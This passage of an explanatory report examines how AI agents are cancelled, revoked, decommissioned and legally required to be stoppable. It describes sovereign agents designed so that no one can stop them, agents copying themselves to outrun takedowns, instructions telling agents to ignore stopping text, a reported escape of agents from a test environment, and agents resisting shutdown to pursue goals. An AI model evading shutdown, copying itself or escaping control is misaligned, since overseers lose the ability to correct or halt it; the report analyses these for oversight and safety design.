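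In all six frameworks, some actions took effect after the operator saw the run cancelled. Both versions of LangGraph also repeated completed actions when a paused run resumed. The frameworks differed most on timeouts. OpenAI's framework does not allow a timeout on a tool it cannot interrupt. With CrewAI, the operator had to wait past the deadline, and the action still took effect.

Khan then ran four language models on LangGraph, 300 times each. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs, or 18%. This happened in 133 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. The models differed in how often they requested actions together in a way that exposed the fault, but LangGraph let the action through whenever a model did so.

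Khan chose three tasks that were especially likely to expose the fault, so the 18% is not an estimate for everyday use. On an independent benchmark of simulated customer service, two models mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time, but GPT-4o still combined several consequential actions in 9 of the 52 batches that contained at least one. Khan also found 13 public bug reports of related failures, but none described an action taking effect while the user was deciding whether to approve it.

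More robust software solves only part of the problem. Khan ran similar tests on Temporal, a system that lets long tasks survive crashes. Temporal did not repeat completed actions, but it let a parallel action through during a pause for approval. Nothing in its documentation suggests that it would block such an action.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that has to release each consequential action before the harness performs it. The harness submits the action with the run's identifier and a key that stays the same if the harness tries again. The gate then applies these rules in order:

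1. If the operator has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected it, refuse.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

Only the held action has to wait, so the purchasing agent could keep reading price lists while a person considers an order. If nobody decides, the action stays on hold unless an operator has added a timer that rejects it after a set period. If the harness cannot reach the gate, it must not perform the action.

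With the gate in place, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. In a separate test on the customer service benchmark, the gate released all 20 of the agent's legitimate changes. It delayed each change by a median of 1.1 milliseconds, in sessions that lasted more than half a minute. Connecting a Python framework took 22 lines of code, plus the work of finding every tool that needs the gate. Random testing and model checking exposed two errors in early versions of the gate, one of which could have released the same action twice.

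These results depend on every consequential action passing through the gate. Khan enforced this with operating-system rules that blocked a tool's network access to everything except the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, the tool's network requests fail instead of going ahead unchecked. But the supplier controls the operating system on its own server and could remove the rules there.

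The manufacturer could instead run the gate on its own server and keep the order token there. Then neither the agent nor a copy of it could place an order without going through the gate, whatever the supplier did to the harness. The agent could not place orders while disconnected from the manufacturer, as with any arrangement that requires fresh permission.

A gate cannot undo an action it has already released. If it had released the reservation at 10:12, cancelling the run at 10:20 would leave the reservation in place. The gate could still refuse the confirmation at 10:45, but only if the sub-agent's harness also had to go through the gate and submitted the confirmation as part of the cancelled run.

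### When a revocation is complete

A company with many services usually sends notice of a revocation through several systems. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides this process into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, queues a notice, and gets an acknowledgment from a receiving system. The receiving system stores the notice, and then every gateway (a program that guards access to a tool) starts refusing the agent. Finally, someone checks that none of the agent's actions took effect during a set period afterwards.

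The researchers tested what happens when a revocation notice gets stuck on its way to the gateways. They used 16 rented servers, including eight gateways in front of a file service and a database. Two receiving systems each passed notices to four gateways. The researchers cut the connection between one receiving system and its gateways, then revoked the agent's authority. That system acknowledged and stored the notice but couldn't pass it on. In each of 60 rounds, 112 of 225 calls took effect after the revocation. Once the researchers restored the connection and the notice arrived, the gateways refused every call.

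The 112 calls were exactly those assigned to the four cut-off gateways, so the experiment shows what happens when gateways are cut off but not how often that occurs. In a further test, an agent chose its own next steps after the revocation. With the connection cut, it made 344 more calls, and 145 actions took effect. With the connection working, it made 31 more calls, and the gateways refused them all.

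Liu and colleagues also prove that no monitoring program can solve this using only the first four stages. Until the notice leaves the receiving system, a case in which every gateway gets it looks identical to a case in which one gateway misses it, so a program that sees only those stages has to give the same answer in both. The manufacturer therefore needs the order server to confirm that it now refuses the agent, as well as a check of the orders placed afterwards. Even then, the result covers only the gateways, calls and period the manufacturer listed in advance.

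A signed notice has the same limitation. *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a standard revocation statement that anyone can verify offline. Such a statement would let the purchasing platform check that a revocation is genuine, but the manufacturer would still need evidence that the platform had received it and acted on it.

### Retiring one authority and accounting for its work

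In the opening example, the manufacturer could have prevented the order by shutting down the sub-agent, but this would also have ended the tool-price searches it does for maintenance. If left running, the sub-agent could use its permission from maintenance to finish the purchasing agent's work.

Zhu and Wang set out to solve this two-root problem. A root is an original grant of authority from which other permissions derive. Here, purchasing ($P$) and maintenance ($M$) are separate roots. *VERA*, the method for withdrawing a single delegation, determines which agents keep their authority after a withdrawal. Zhu and Wang also ask whether anything already started under the withdrawn authority can still take effect. If nothing can, they call that root quiescent, even if other roots remain active.

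Their protocol first retires the old authority. A central ledger raises the epoch for purchasing, say from 7 to 8, after which nobody can issue or delegate permissions under epoch 7. In the same step, the ledger fixes a list of every host, service and message channel that epoch 7 work could reach, and the set $T$ of all messages this work had already sent between them, including the one to the sub-agent.

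The software then works out which tasks depend on the retired authority. Each task $x$ has a record of the sets of roots that would be enough to authorize it, $\Sigma(x)$, and of the set it is actually using. Suppose the sub-agent has three tasks, all of which currently use purchasing's authority:

| Task | Sufficient roots, $\Sigma(x)$ | After purchasing's authority ends |
|---|---|---|
| Collect tool prices for both departments | $\{P\}$ or $\{M\}$ | Can continue under $M$ |
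| Confirm the valve reservation | $\{P\}$ | Must end |
| Share a delivery between the departments | $\{P, M\}$ | Must end, because it needs both |

The first task does not switch to maintenance's authority automatically. In a single step, the software must check that this authority is still valid and record the switch, without altering or widening the task. Otherwise, someone could keep a purchasing task running by relabeling it.

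After the ledger retires the authority, a service can still accept work that already has permission, so each service also has to install a fence. Suppose the ledger retires epoch 7 at 10:20:00 and the purchasing platform installs its fence at 10:20:03. An order the platform accepted at 10:20:02 stands, but the platform has to issue a signed receipt for it. The platform refuses any order under epoch 7 that arrives after the fence. Each service uses the sequence of events in its own log to determine what came before its fence, so the services do not need synchronized clocks.

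The fence has to be at the last point where the service can still reject the action. For the reserved valves, that point is the confirmation. If the platform checked the epoch only when accepting new reservations, the order would still go through at 10:45, even though the fence was in place by 10:20:03.

Next, the software accounts for every handover. Two services can both truthfully report that they have no work outstanding while a message is traveling between them. Every message therefore has a unique identifier and needs exactly one recorded outcome: the recipient accepted it as a listed task, a fence rejected it, or it expired under a deadline that the service enforces. If $S$ is the set of messages that the senders report and $R$ is the set with a recorded outcome, the protocol requires

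$$S = T = R.$$

Comparing totals would not be enough, because a lost message and a duplicate would cancel out.

Each host and service then signs a certificate covering its fence, its remaining tasks and the messages it sent or received. A verifier checks that all the certificates refer to the same stop and the same list of services, and returns one of three verdicts:

- Not quiescent: the evidence shows that something can still act under the old authority, or that a service accepted an action after its fence.
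- Indeterminate: the verifier knows of no such problem, but some evidence is missing, outdated or contradictory.
- Quiescent: every certificate is complete, every fence is in place and every message has an outcome.

Waiting longer never turns either of the other verdicts into "quiescent". A quiescent verdict also does not undo earlier actions, so the order from 10:20:02 is still valid and the manufacturer has to cancel it with the seller.

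### How this differs from detecting that a computation has ended

A computation spread over many machines has finished when every process is idle and no message is in transit. Dijkstra and Scholten published a method for detecting this in 1980. In their method, a process that becomes active does not acknowledge the message that activated it until it is idle again and has received acknowledgments for every message it sent. When the process that started the computation has received all its acknowledgments, the whole computation has finished.

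Zhu and Wang take from this work the rule that messages in transit must be counted. But whether processes are idle does not show whether an agent still has authority. The sub-agent may be busy with maintenance work long after purchasing's authority has ended, and every process may be idle at 10:30 while a timer is set to confirm a reservation at 10:45. The protocol therefore relies on fences at the services rather than inferring from the state of the processes that nothing more will happen.

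### What 17 cases and 44 forgeries can show

Zhu and Wang tested a version of the protocol on 17 cases with a simulated service. In two cases, the operator only cancelled the task, and an action the worker had scheduled earlier still took effect after the worker confirmed the cancellation. In another case, the ledger retired the authority but the service had no fence, and the action again took effect. When the ledger retired the authority and the service had a fence, the service refused the same action in both cases tested. It also refused the action after a restart and when a program tried to act on an outdated copy of the ledger.

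Eleven of the 17 cases led to a verdict on the root, which was quiescent in six, not quiescent in three, and indeterminate in two because evidence was missing. All 17 cases had the expected result, and a separately written checking program produced the same results.

The researchers then falsified the records in 44 ways, for instance by making a message appear to have been sent after the stop. They recomputed the hashes each time, so the checker could not detect the change from a mismatched hash. It rejected all 44 forgeries.

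These tests give some evidence that the program follows its own rules, and they identify the fence as the part that blocks a late action. They do not provide a failure rate, because Zhu and Wang designed the cases to exercise particular rules. The tests also involved no outside service. According to Zhu and Wang, MCP and A2A task statuses and OAuth revocation each supply only part of the evidence a certificate needs. If a service offers nothing more, the verdict would be indeterminate.

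### A host that supplies no evidence

Suppose the purchasing platform and the rented server both provide complete certificates, but the supplier sends nothing. The supplier's server may have no work left from the purchasing agent, or it may have a timer that will use the old authority tomorrow at a service without a fence. If the manufacturer cannot inspect the supplier's server or block the timer's effects, it cannot tell which is true.

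Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier limited to this evidence can avoid both answering "quiescent" when the timer exists and withholding that answer when the server is clear, so they require the verdict "indeterminate". The manufacturer can't remove the supplier's server from the list to get a better answer, because the list must include every host that the old authority could reach.

The other certificates are still useful when a verdict is indeterminate. The platform's certificate still shows that the platform will accept no more orders under epoch 7, even from a copy of the agent on the supplier's server. The manufacturer can then concentrate on any other services the agent could reach from that server.

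A false certificate would be worse than no certificate. A signature proves only that the supplier made a statement, and the supplier has a reason to lie. Zhu and Wang's guarantee depends on hosts and services reporting honestly.

Sealing the agent in an enclave could reduce this dependence if the attested code signed a list of its own pending tasks. The supplier could still withhold the list, but could not forge one without breaking the enclave. Separate monitoring hardware might also help. *Law at the Speed of AI* mentions NVIDIA Sentry, a hardware design that monitors agents from outside the host's control. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary. A report from such hardware would cover only the machine it monitors, not messages that had already left it.

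### Closing the agent's accounts

To retire the purchasing agent for good, the manufacturer also has to remove the agent's identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, which permanently removes an agent's identity and permissions. A revoked agent may still have a registration and trusted connections to other services. These are inactive, but someone could use them later.

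A company de-provisions an agent by deleting it from the central identity system, which also invalidates its credentials, and then notifying every connected organization. The paper suggests the Shared Signals Framework for these notices. Liu and colleagues used software based on that framework in their main experiment, so the manufacturer should not treat an acknowledged notice as proof that a partner has removed the agent.

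*From Revocation to Closure*, a 2026 technical note by Lee, covers the evidence for decommissioning an agent. According to Zhu and Wang, Lee's method checks submitted evidence against a written specification in four areas: authority, execution, commitments and operational state. The method does not stop the agent, but a protocol like Zhu and Wang's could produce some of the evidence. For the purchasing agent, the evidence file might contain the following.

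| Area | Evidence the manufacturer could collect |
|---|---|
| Authority | The retired epoch, and confirmation from each service that it refuses the old credentials |
| Execution | Reports from every host that the agent, its sub-agents and their timers have ended or now work under another authority |
| Commitments | A list of accepted orders and reservations, and what happened to each |
| Operational state | Confirmation that hosts have deleted or archived the agent's memory, checkpoints and keys |

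An abrupt shutdown can cause harm, for instance if a production line is waiting for parts the agent has only partly ordered. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that the parties agree in advance on notice periods and on when to narrow an agent's permissions instead of ending them. The manufacturer could let the agent track existing deliveries for a week but not place new orders.

*Decommission*, part of an Australian government standard for AI agents, requires agencies to shut down an agent's processes securely, decommission its data and memory, and remove or repurpose its tools, logs and other resources. Deleting the logs too early would destroy the evidence that the shutdown worked, so the manufacturer should keep the certificates, receipts and message records after it deletes the agent's memory and keys. If 20 valves arrive in January, it can use those records to check whether the platform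 accepted the order before the fence or let it through afterwards.

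## Agents built so that their makers cannot stop them

Unlike the manufacturers discussed so far, some developers give up the ability to stop their agents so that other people can trust the agents with their money.

Suppose ten small manufacturers want to buy valves together at a bulk discount. Each puts €5,000 into a shared fund, and a developer builds an agent to spend it. The members worry that the developer will steal the €50,000, so the developer runs the agent in an enclave, where it generates the private key to the cryptocurrency wallet that holds the fund. Only the code in the enclave has this key, and nobody can spend the money without it. Attestation shows the members which code is running there. The agent keeps a 2% commission to pay for its server and its model. Its code accepts no updates and no stop command, so the developer cannot redirect the money or change the buying rules.

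In *Trustless Autonomy* (2025), Hu, Liu and Rong call an agent autonomous if it acts without continuous supervision, even if somebody can still take control of it, and sovereign if no higher power can override its decisions. In *Sovereign Agents* (2026), Hu and Rong argue that an agent inherits sovereignty from the infrastructure it runs on. That infrastructure usually combines enclaves with a blockchain, a record that many independent computers keep jointly so that none can change it alone.

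### Four levels of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains and spends its own resources and needs no continuing human participation. Such an agent works without live oversight, earns enough to support itself, can move or copy itself between hosts, and adapts when conditions change. The paper describes four levels leading to this kind of agent.

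| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses tools and carries out long tasks, at a sponsor's expense | Ending the process or withdrawing its credentials |
| 2 | Earns enough to cover its own costs | Shutting down its host, however much money it has |
| 3 | Starts copies of itself on other hosts | Taking copies down faster than they multiply, or a change it can't adapt to |
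| 4 | Also revises its own strategies, tools and code | Nothing that a single party controls |

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue $R$ covers its operating costs $C$:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \ge C.$$

If the valve buyers' agent pays €600 a month for its server and model, its commission covers the bill once it buys €30,000 worth of valves a month.

For level 3, Qu and colleagues require that the agent start new copies faster than others take them down, $\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$. This makes long-term survival possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both rates are constant and the copies succeed or fail independently, a family that starts with $n$ copies eventually dies out with probability

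$$\left(\frac{\lambda_{\text{takedown}}}{\lambda_{\text{spawn}}}\right)^n.$$

If each copy lasts 20 days and starts another every 10 days, on average, a family that starts with one copy has a 50% chance of dying out, while one that starts with ten has a chance of about 0.1%. These figures assume that copies fail independently, but copies that share a wallet or a sales platform can all fail at once. Each copy also has to earn enough to cover its running costs, and ten agents may not find ten times as much work.

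Qu and colleagues know of no agent that has reached level 4, but they argue that all the technical parts already exist and that such agents could appear soon. There is little evidence on what agents can earn. They cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model maker's estimate that its model costs about $1 an hour to run under certain settings. At that rate, a full week would have cost the agent $168, leaving $32 for other expenses. On a test of complete freelance projects, a leading agent succeeded at only 2.5%, though that result dates from 2025 and probably understates what agents can do now. Other obstacles are small errors that build up over long tasks and changes an agent makes to itself that break existing functions.

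*Toward Web 4.0*, a 2026 classification of blockchain-based agents, puts self-funding agents in one of the categories with the fewest examples. But companies are already advertising the idea. EigenCloud's *The sovereign AI agent era is here* describes a cartoonist agent that earns money "for its survival", though people help improve it.

### The case for and against removing the override

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had deployed such agents and analyzed ten recorded talks to find out why people build them. The main motive was trust. One participant said that investors needn't fear a sudden sale of an agent's assets if no human holds the keys. Another pointed out that an agent goes on applying a policy after the people who wrote it have left. Participants also distrusted companies that can change or censor a service on their own. The researchers found many participants through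 personal contacts, and most were developers or industry pioneers, so the study doesn't show whether ordinary depositors want these agents.

Qu and colleagues add a commercial motive, since an agent that can switch platforms is less vulnerable to having an account suspended. A few people have other reasons. *On the loose*, an essay in Dean W. Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes its writer's meetings with people who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. Some see the release as performance art, and others believe that computation can never be unsafe.

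The main objection is that an enclave protects a faulty agent as well as a sound one. If the developer typed a price limit of €400 instead of €40, the agent might spend the whole fund on valves at €90 each. The members would get 555 valves instead of at least 1,250, and nobody could correct the limit. A sound agent can also go wrong later, as its memory fills with false or misleading information.

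The members may also find nobody to hold responsible. The developer may be anonymous, and even an identifiable developer may be unable to repair the agent. One interview participant accepted legal responsibility for an agent because their team could still keep it running or shut it down. By that reasoning, a developer who wants to avoid liability has a motive to give up control.

Supporters reply that an override brings back the problem they set out to solve, because criminals can bribe or hack whoever holds it. Hu and colleagues agree that a kill switch defeats the purpose of the design by keeping a human in central control.

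However, a person who can stop an agent need not be able to take its money. The developer could write the code so that a stop command ends all buying and returns the remaining deposits to the members, and so that no command can send the money anywhere else. The members could check this through attestation before paying in. A single keyholder might still stop the agent when it suited them, for instance to protect a competitor from a large order, so the code could require six of the ten members to sign a stop command. Some of the people Hu and colleagues interviewed proposed similar safeguards, such as human "counselors" who can veto risky actions or jointly freeze an agent.

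Shared control lets a person hold a stop key without watching the agent all day. This also partly answers *The Agent Economy* (2026), which warns that people cannot manually oversee millions of agents. That warning is still a good reason not to require approval for every action.

Shared control works less well against censorship. EigenCloud also advertises an agent that takes anonymous tips from whistleblowers. If six people could shut it down, a government could pressure them. Removing the override would protect the agent from that government, but nobody could then stop the agent if it published false accusations. The choice therefore depends on whether outside pressure or an uncorrected error would do more harm, and for a valve fund the error seems more dangerous.

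### Spore.fun

The best-documented attempt to build sovereign agents is Spore.fun, which a team at Phala Network, a network of servers with enclaves, launched in December 2024. Hu and Rong (2025) studied the project in *Spore in the Wild*, using blockchain records, interviews with two of the developers, and the original agent's 17,214 social media posts from January to April 2025.

Each agent issued its own meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mostly for fun or speculation, and was supposed to pay for its computing from the proceeds. An agent whose coin reached a total market value of $500,000 could create offspring with slightly altered settings. An agent whose coin did not reach this value within a set time, such as 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself.

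The agents posted on the social network X, issued coins and reproduced as planned. The original agent had 13 descendants over four further generations. By May 18, 2025, only the original was still alive, with a coin valued at $1.1 million and about $114,000 in its wallet.

Automated traders disrupted the experiment by buying up new coins the moment they appeared, and the developers had to rewrite the launch procedure twice to protect later generations. Other users repeated an insult so often that it entered an agent's memory and the agent began using it. Two agents with identical code, Adam and Eve, came to give opposite answers about whether people should help design their offspring. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' separate memories and the randomness of language models. Attestation could not have revealed this drift, because the two agents' code was the same.

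The agents' developers kept a kill switch, although Phala advertises that the agents evolve "without human intervention". A developer told Hu and colleagues that the server would stop running an agent if the market value of its coin fell for two weeks. Hu and Rong report that the developers could also end any agent at will. X also had power over the agents, since it limits how often accounts can post and requires a verified phone number for automated access.

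Spore.fun shows that agents in enclaves can hold money, attract buyers and start successors. Hu and Rong report no attempt by developers to stop an agent, so their work doesn't establish whether one could survive such an attempt. They also report no agent moving to a host outside Phala's network. The agents' income came from speculation, which tells us little about whether an agent could support itself through useful work. Qu and colleagues consider agents that rely on meme coins fragile, because a change in one platform's policy can end their income.

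### Agents that outlive their owners

An agent that pays its own bills can keep running after the person who deployed it has died or lost the keys. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, explores this possibility in an imagined future. It offers no evidence that such agents are common now.

An agent on a blockchain stops when its wallet is empty, but anyone can restart it years later by sending it money. This undermines Baumann's energy concept, which works only if nobody but the operator can supply more energy. An agent that can earn money or receive gifts can keep running without its operator's consent.

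Hu and Fangting see three options for an ownerless agent: terminate it, let it own itself, or pass it to a new owner. They choose inheritance and write a fictional technical standard for it, dated 2035. Under the standard, every agent must have a human owner, who can name an heir. When a register records the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. If nobody does, a vote among verified humans can choose a new owner.

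They then consider how their own rules could be abused. Thieves could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, or hide a death so that they can keep using the owner's keys. Automatic inheritance could reward someone for killing the owner of a valuable agent. An agent could also pay people to help create a false human identity, name it as its heir and in effect inherit itself. Stronger identity checks would make this harder but would bring back the institutions that blockchains were meant to avoid. Developers can also ignore the standard.

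With a renewal deadline, nobody would have to prove a death. For example, the valve fund could return its money unless the members signed a renewal once a year. It would then close if the members died, lost their keys or neglected it, but also if they merely forgot to renew. The deadline should be part of a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, because the agent's host could tamper with the agent's clock.

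### Whether "unstoppable" is accurate

The definition from Qu and colleagues requires only that no single party can easily shut the agent down. News coverage such as Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) goes further and suggests that nothing can stop these agents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a wallet doesn't make an agent independent, because people can still shut down the models and servers it uses.

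Smart contracts come closer to being unstoppable than agents based on language models do. Hu and Fangting recall that halting one smart contract, The DAO, in 2016 required a disputed change to the entire Ethereum blockchain. Language models need far more computation than a blockchain can provide, so they run on ordinary servers. One participant in *Trustless Autonomy* said most current agents stop working when someone cuts off their data feeds or access to other software.

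The table shows what the valve buyers' agent depends on and what outsiders would have to do to stop it.

| What the agent needs | What it would take to cut it off | How the agent might continue |
|---|---|---|
| A host | The hosting company identifies the agent's enclave and ends it | Restart elsewhere, if its state and keys survive |
| A model | The provider recognizes its calls and refuses them | Another provider or a downloadable model |
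| Money | The issuer of its digital currency freezes the wallet, or sellers refuse payment from it | A currency that no company issues, or services it has already paid for |
| Trusted hardware | The chip maker stops vouching for the processor | A different processor; an enclave that is already running may also continue |
| A place to buy valves | The purchasing platform refuses its orders | Another platform or a new account |

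Outsiders can stop the agent by cutting off every source of any one thing in the table that it cannot do without. An agent with five hosts and three models still can't buy valves if the only platform that sells them refuses its orders. If many platforms sell them, all of them have to recognize the agent and agree to refuse its orders.

If the wallet's key exists only in the enclave, ending the enclave also destroys the key, and the members lose whatever is left of the fund. A developer who wants the agent to survive needs a way to pass the key to a new enclave. One developer in *Trustless Autonomy* described a key management service that can be governed by one key, several keyholders or a vote. Whoever governs such a service may be able to refuse the agent its key, which would restore a form of override.

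The choice of host involves another compromise. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post about enclaves on an Ethereum research forum, explains that cloud attestation often relies on the cloud company's own checking service, through which the company in effect vouches that the enclave is in its protected building. The building helps protect the chip from physical attacks, but the company can switch off the server. An agent on a volunteer's computer doesn't depend on a large cloud company, but the volunteer can open the case and try to extract the key.

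Freezing an agent's money can also be a slow way to stop it. An agent that has paid for six months of computing can keep running for that long with a frozen wallet. The freeze would also trap the members' deposits. Even so, Qu and colleagues suggest making an agent's assets available for legal remedies, because courts need something they can seize. Hyperdimensional argues that an agent cannot copy itself without limit because computing is expensive.

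The same essay describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and entered the network of another company, Hugging Face. The agents were out of control but not self-sovereign, because the model was still running on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could have switched it off. An agent with a long-term goal may also resist shutdown, because it cannot pursue the goal once it has stopped.

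A service can refuse a particular agent only if it can recognize that agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil and Al Kafi, 2026) proposes digital identities that tie an agent's actions to an accountable human. An essay in Hyperdimensional proposes permanent identifiers for agents without a human owner too, so that services could exclude those that commit crimes and freeze their assets. The essay opposes a complete ban, arguing that it would push lawful agents into crime. But an excluded agent could return under a new name unless services also refused agents with no identifier and made new identifiers hard to get.

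### Halting an agent through what it reads

An outsider who controls none of these dependencies may still control a website that the agent visits. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) tested whether text on a web page could make an agent abandon a harmful task. A later version of its benchmark, KILLBENCH, covers 550 harmful requests, several recent models and four kinds of stopping text.

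In the best result, one method stopped 98% of the agents using one model as soon as they encountered the text, before they did any harm. That figure excludes agents that had already refused the task on their own. Averaged over all the models and setups, the same method stopped 47%. A plain legal warning stopped 23% on average, but almost none of the agents that used a model without safety training.

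Averaged over all four methods, the text stopped 46% of agents based on GPT-5.2 but only 9% of those based on Gemma 4. Agents whose instructions told them to ignore such text were much harder to stop, and even the best method worked on only 16% of them. A developer who wants an unstoppable agent would presumably include that instruction.

The text also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. A GPT-5.2 agent completed 79% of a set of harmless tasks without the text, 22% with the method that had the best average, and less than 2% with two of the other methods. A purchasing platform that put such text on every page would drive away its legitimate customers' agents. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting the text to sensitive pages, such as those for payments.

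These figures are also optimistic, because the benchmark made sure every agent that hadn't already refused saw the text. If only half of the agents on a real website read the relevant page, an average success rate of 47% would fall to about 24%. Each combination was run only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

Even a successful halt ends only the current task. The agent's wallet, memory and copies remain, and its harness may start the next task a minute later. It would be better for the purchasing platform to reject the agent's orders, because that works whether or not the model follows an instruction to stop.

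## When users, operators, hosts and the law disagree over who may stop or move an agent

Nobody could stop the valve buyers' agent, but several parties have some power to halt or move most portable agents, and those parties can disagree. An operator might suspend an agent that its user wants to keep running, or a host might demand to inspect an agent that its operator has promised to keep sealed. The law settles these disputes only in part. It requires some companies to ensure their systems can be stopped and gives people and businesses some rights to take their data elsewhere.

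### Duties to make a system stoppable

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to monitor it, override its output and interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The developer must build in the controls, specify measures for the organization using the system, or do both.

High-risk systems include those for recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Buying valves is not on the list, but if the manufacturer built a similar agent to rank job applicants, that agent would have to include a stop procedure.

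If a developer has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. Article 26 requires an organization using such a system to suspend use if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products, partly because the technical standards were delayed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared by then.

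Systems already on the market when the rules start will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. It isn't obvious how the exemption applies to a portable agent, which may change its model and harness in a single move.

Article 14 also does not mention copies, so it leaves open whether a button that halts an agent on one machine is enough if a second copy is running elsewhere. California's legislature tried to define a complete stop in SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. As introduced, it defined this as stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer that a person owned, controlled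 or rented. The final definition covered a model, its training and its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them.

A developer that releases weights for download could not have met a broader duty, since it cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. But the narrower definition leaves out a copy that has escaped its developer's control, which a government might most want to stop. The bill would also have required companies renting out very large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources certain customers were using to train or run models. These hosts could then have stopped a model without relying on its developer.

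California passed a different law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, including a loss of control that kills or injures someone, but it does not require a shutdown capability. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also focuses on safety plans and incident reports.

States can also sue AI developers. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including the Hugging Face incident. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

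### What a person or company may take away

Article 20 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people obtain, in a machine-readable format, the personal data they have provided to an organization and pass it to another. The right applies when the processing is automated and based on consent or a contract. According to guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, it covers data that an organization observes as someone uses its service, but not the conclusions it draws from that data. If an agent studies a year of calendar entries and notes that its user works badly on Mondays, the right covers the entries but probably not the note. The user can still get a copy of the note under the separate right of access.

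These rules may change. The Council of the EU announced on October 21 that national governments had agreed a position on simplifying the EU's data and privacy rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position is only the starting point for negotiations (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), and the existing GDPR still applies in December 2026. California's privacy law gives residents a similar right to obtain their personal information in a portable form where technically feasible.

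Because its price limits are not personal data, the manufacturer has to rely on the European Union's Data Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The act gives customers of cloud services a right to switch providers or bring their data back to their own computers. The contract may require up to two months' notice, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The move must then normally take no more than 30 days. During this time, the old contract stays in force and the provider has to give reasonable help, according to the text of Article 25 published by another law firm, Hannes Snellman.

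Customers can take their "exportable data" and "digital assets" with them. Exportable data means the data they put into the service and the data their use of it produces. Digital assets include applications they have a right to use independently of the old provider. Under Article 30, in Hannes Snellman's text, the provider need not hand over digital assets that are trade secrets or are protected by intellectual property rights.

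No EU court appears to have applied either law to a portable agent. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to an agent rented as a cloud service.

| Part of the agent | GDPR portability | Data Act switching |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and files from the user | Yes, if they are personal data about the user | Yes |
| Notes written by the agent | Not if they are conclusions about the user | Yes, as output of the service |
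| Unfinished tasks | Only the user's personal data in them | Yes, as data |
| The provider's harness and instructions | No | Not if they are trade secrets or the provider's intellectual property |
| Access tokens issued by the provider | No | No, because they depend on the old contract |
| The running process | No | No |

A customer can therefore take much of what it needs to rebuild an agent, but cannot require anyone to run it. The Data Act comes closest to protecting a working service in its rule for rented infrastructure, such as virtual machines. Under this rule, the old provider must help the customer achieve "functional equivalence", meaning a minimum level of function with materially comparable results for the same input. This test is hard to apply to an agent because a language model can give different answers to the same input on the same machine.

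The Data Act's switching rules can also create the second copy that a careful migration is supposed to prevent. After the move, the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve data, and the old provider has to erase it only after that. During that time, the old provider can lawfully hold the complete state of an agent already running elsewhere. The Act does not require anyone to fence that copy, so the operator has to replace the agent's credentials.

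### A user restarts a suspended agent

Suppose a self-employed translator rents a personal agent to handle quotes, deadlines and invoices. On Monday, the company that operates the agent suspends it because it sent three clients the wrong bank details. That evening, the translator restarts the agent on a home computer, using a downloadable model and the agent's state, which the translator had exported on Sunday.

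The translator can argue that the memory is a record of their own work and that clients are waiting. The company might be wrong about the cause. If it could freeze the only usable copy of a customer's records, it could also use a suspension to win a billing dispute or keep the customer from leaving.

The company can reply that it suspended the agent to protect the clients. The exported memory probably contains the same false bank details, so the restarted agent may send them to a fourth client. The translator may not know enough to find the fault, and the clients will blame the company because they thought they were dealing with its agent.

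The company can enforce part of its suspension. It can revoke the tokens it issued, refuse calls to its model and close any email address it provided. It cannot delete the files on the translator's computer or revoke the password to the translator's own mailbox. The translator can insist on getting the data, but can insist that the company resume the service only if the contract gives them that right.

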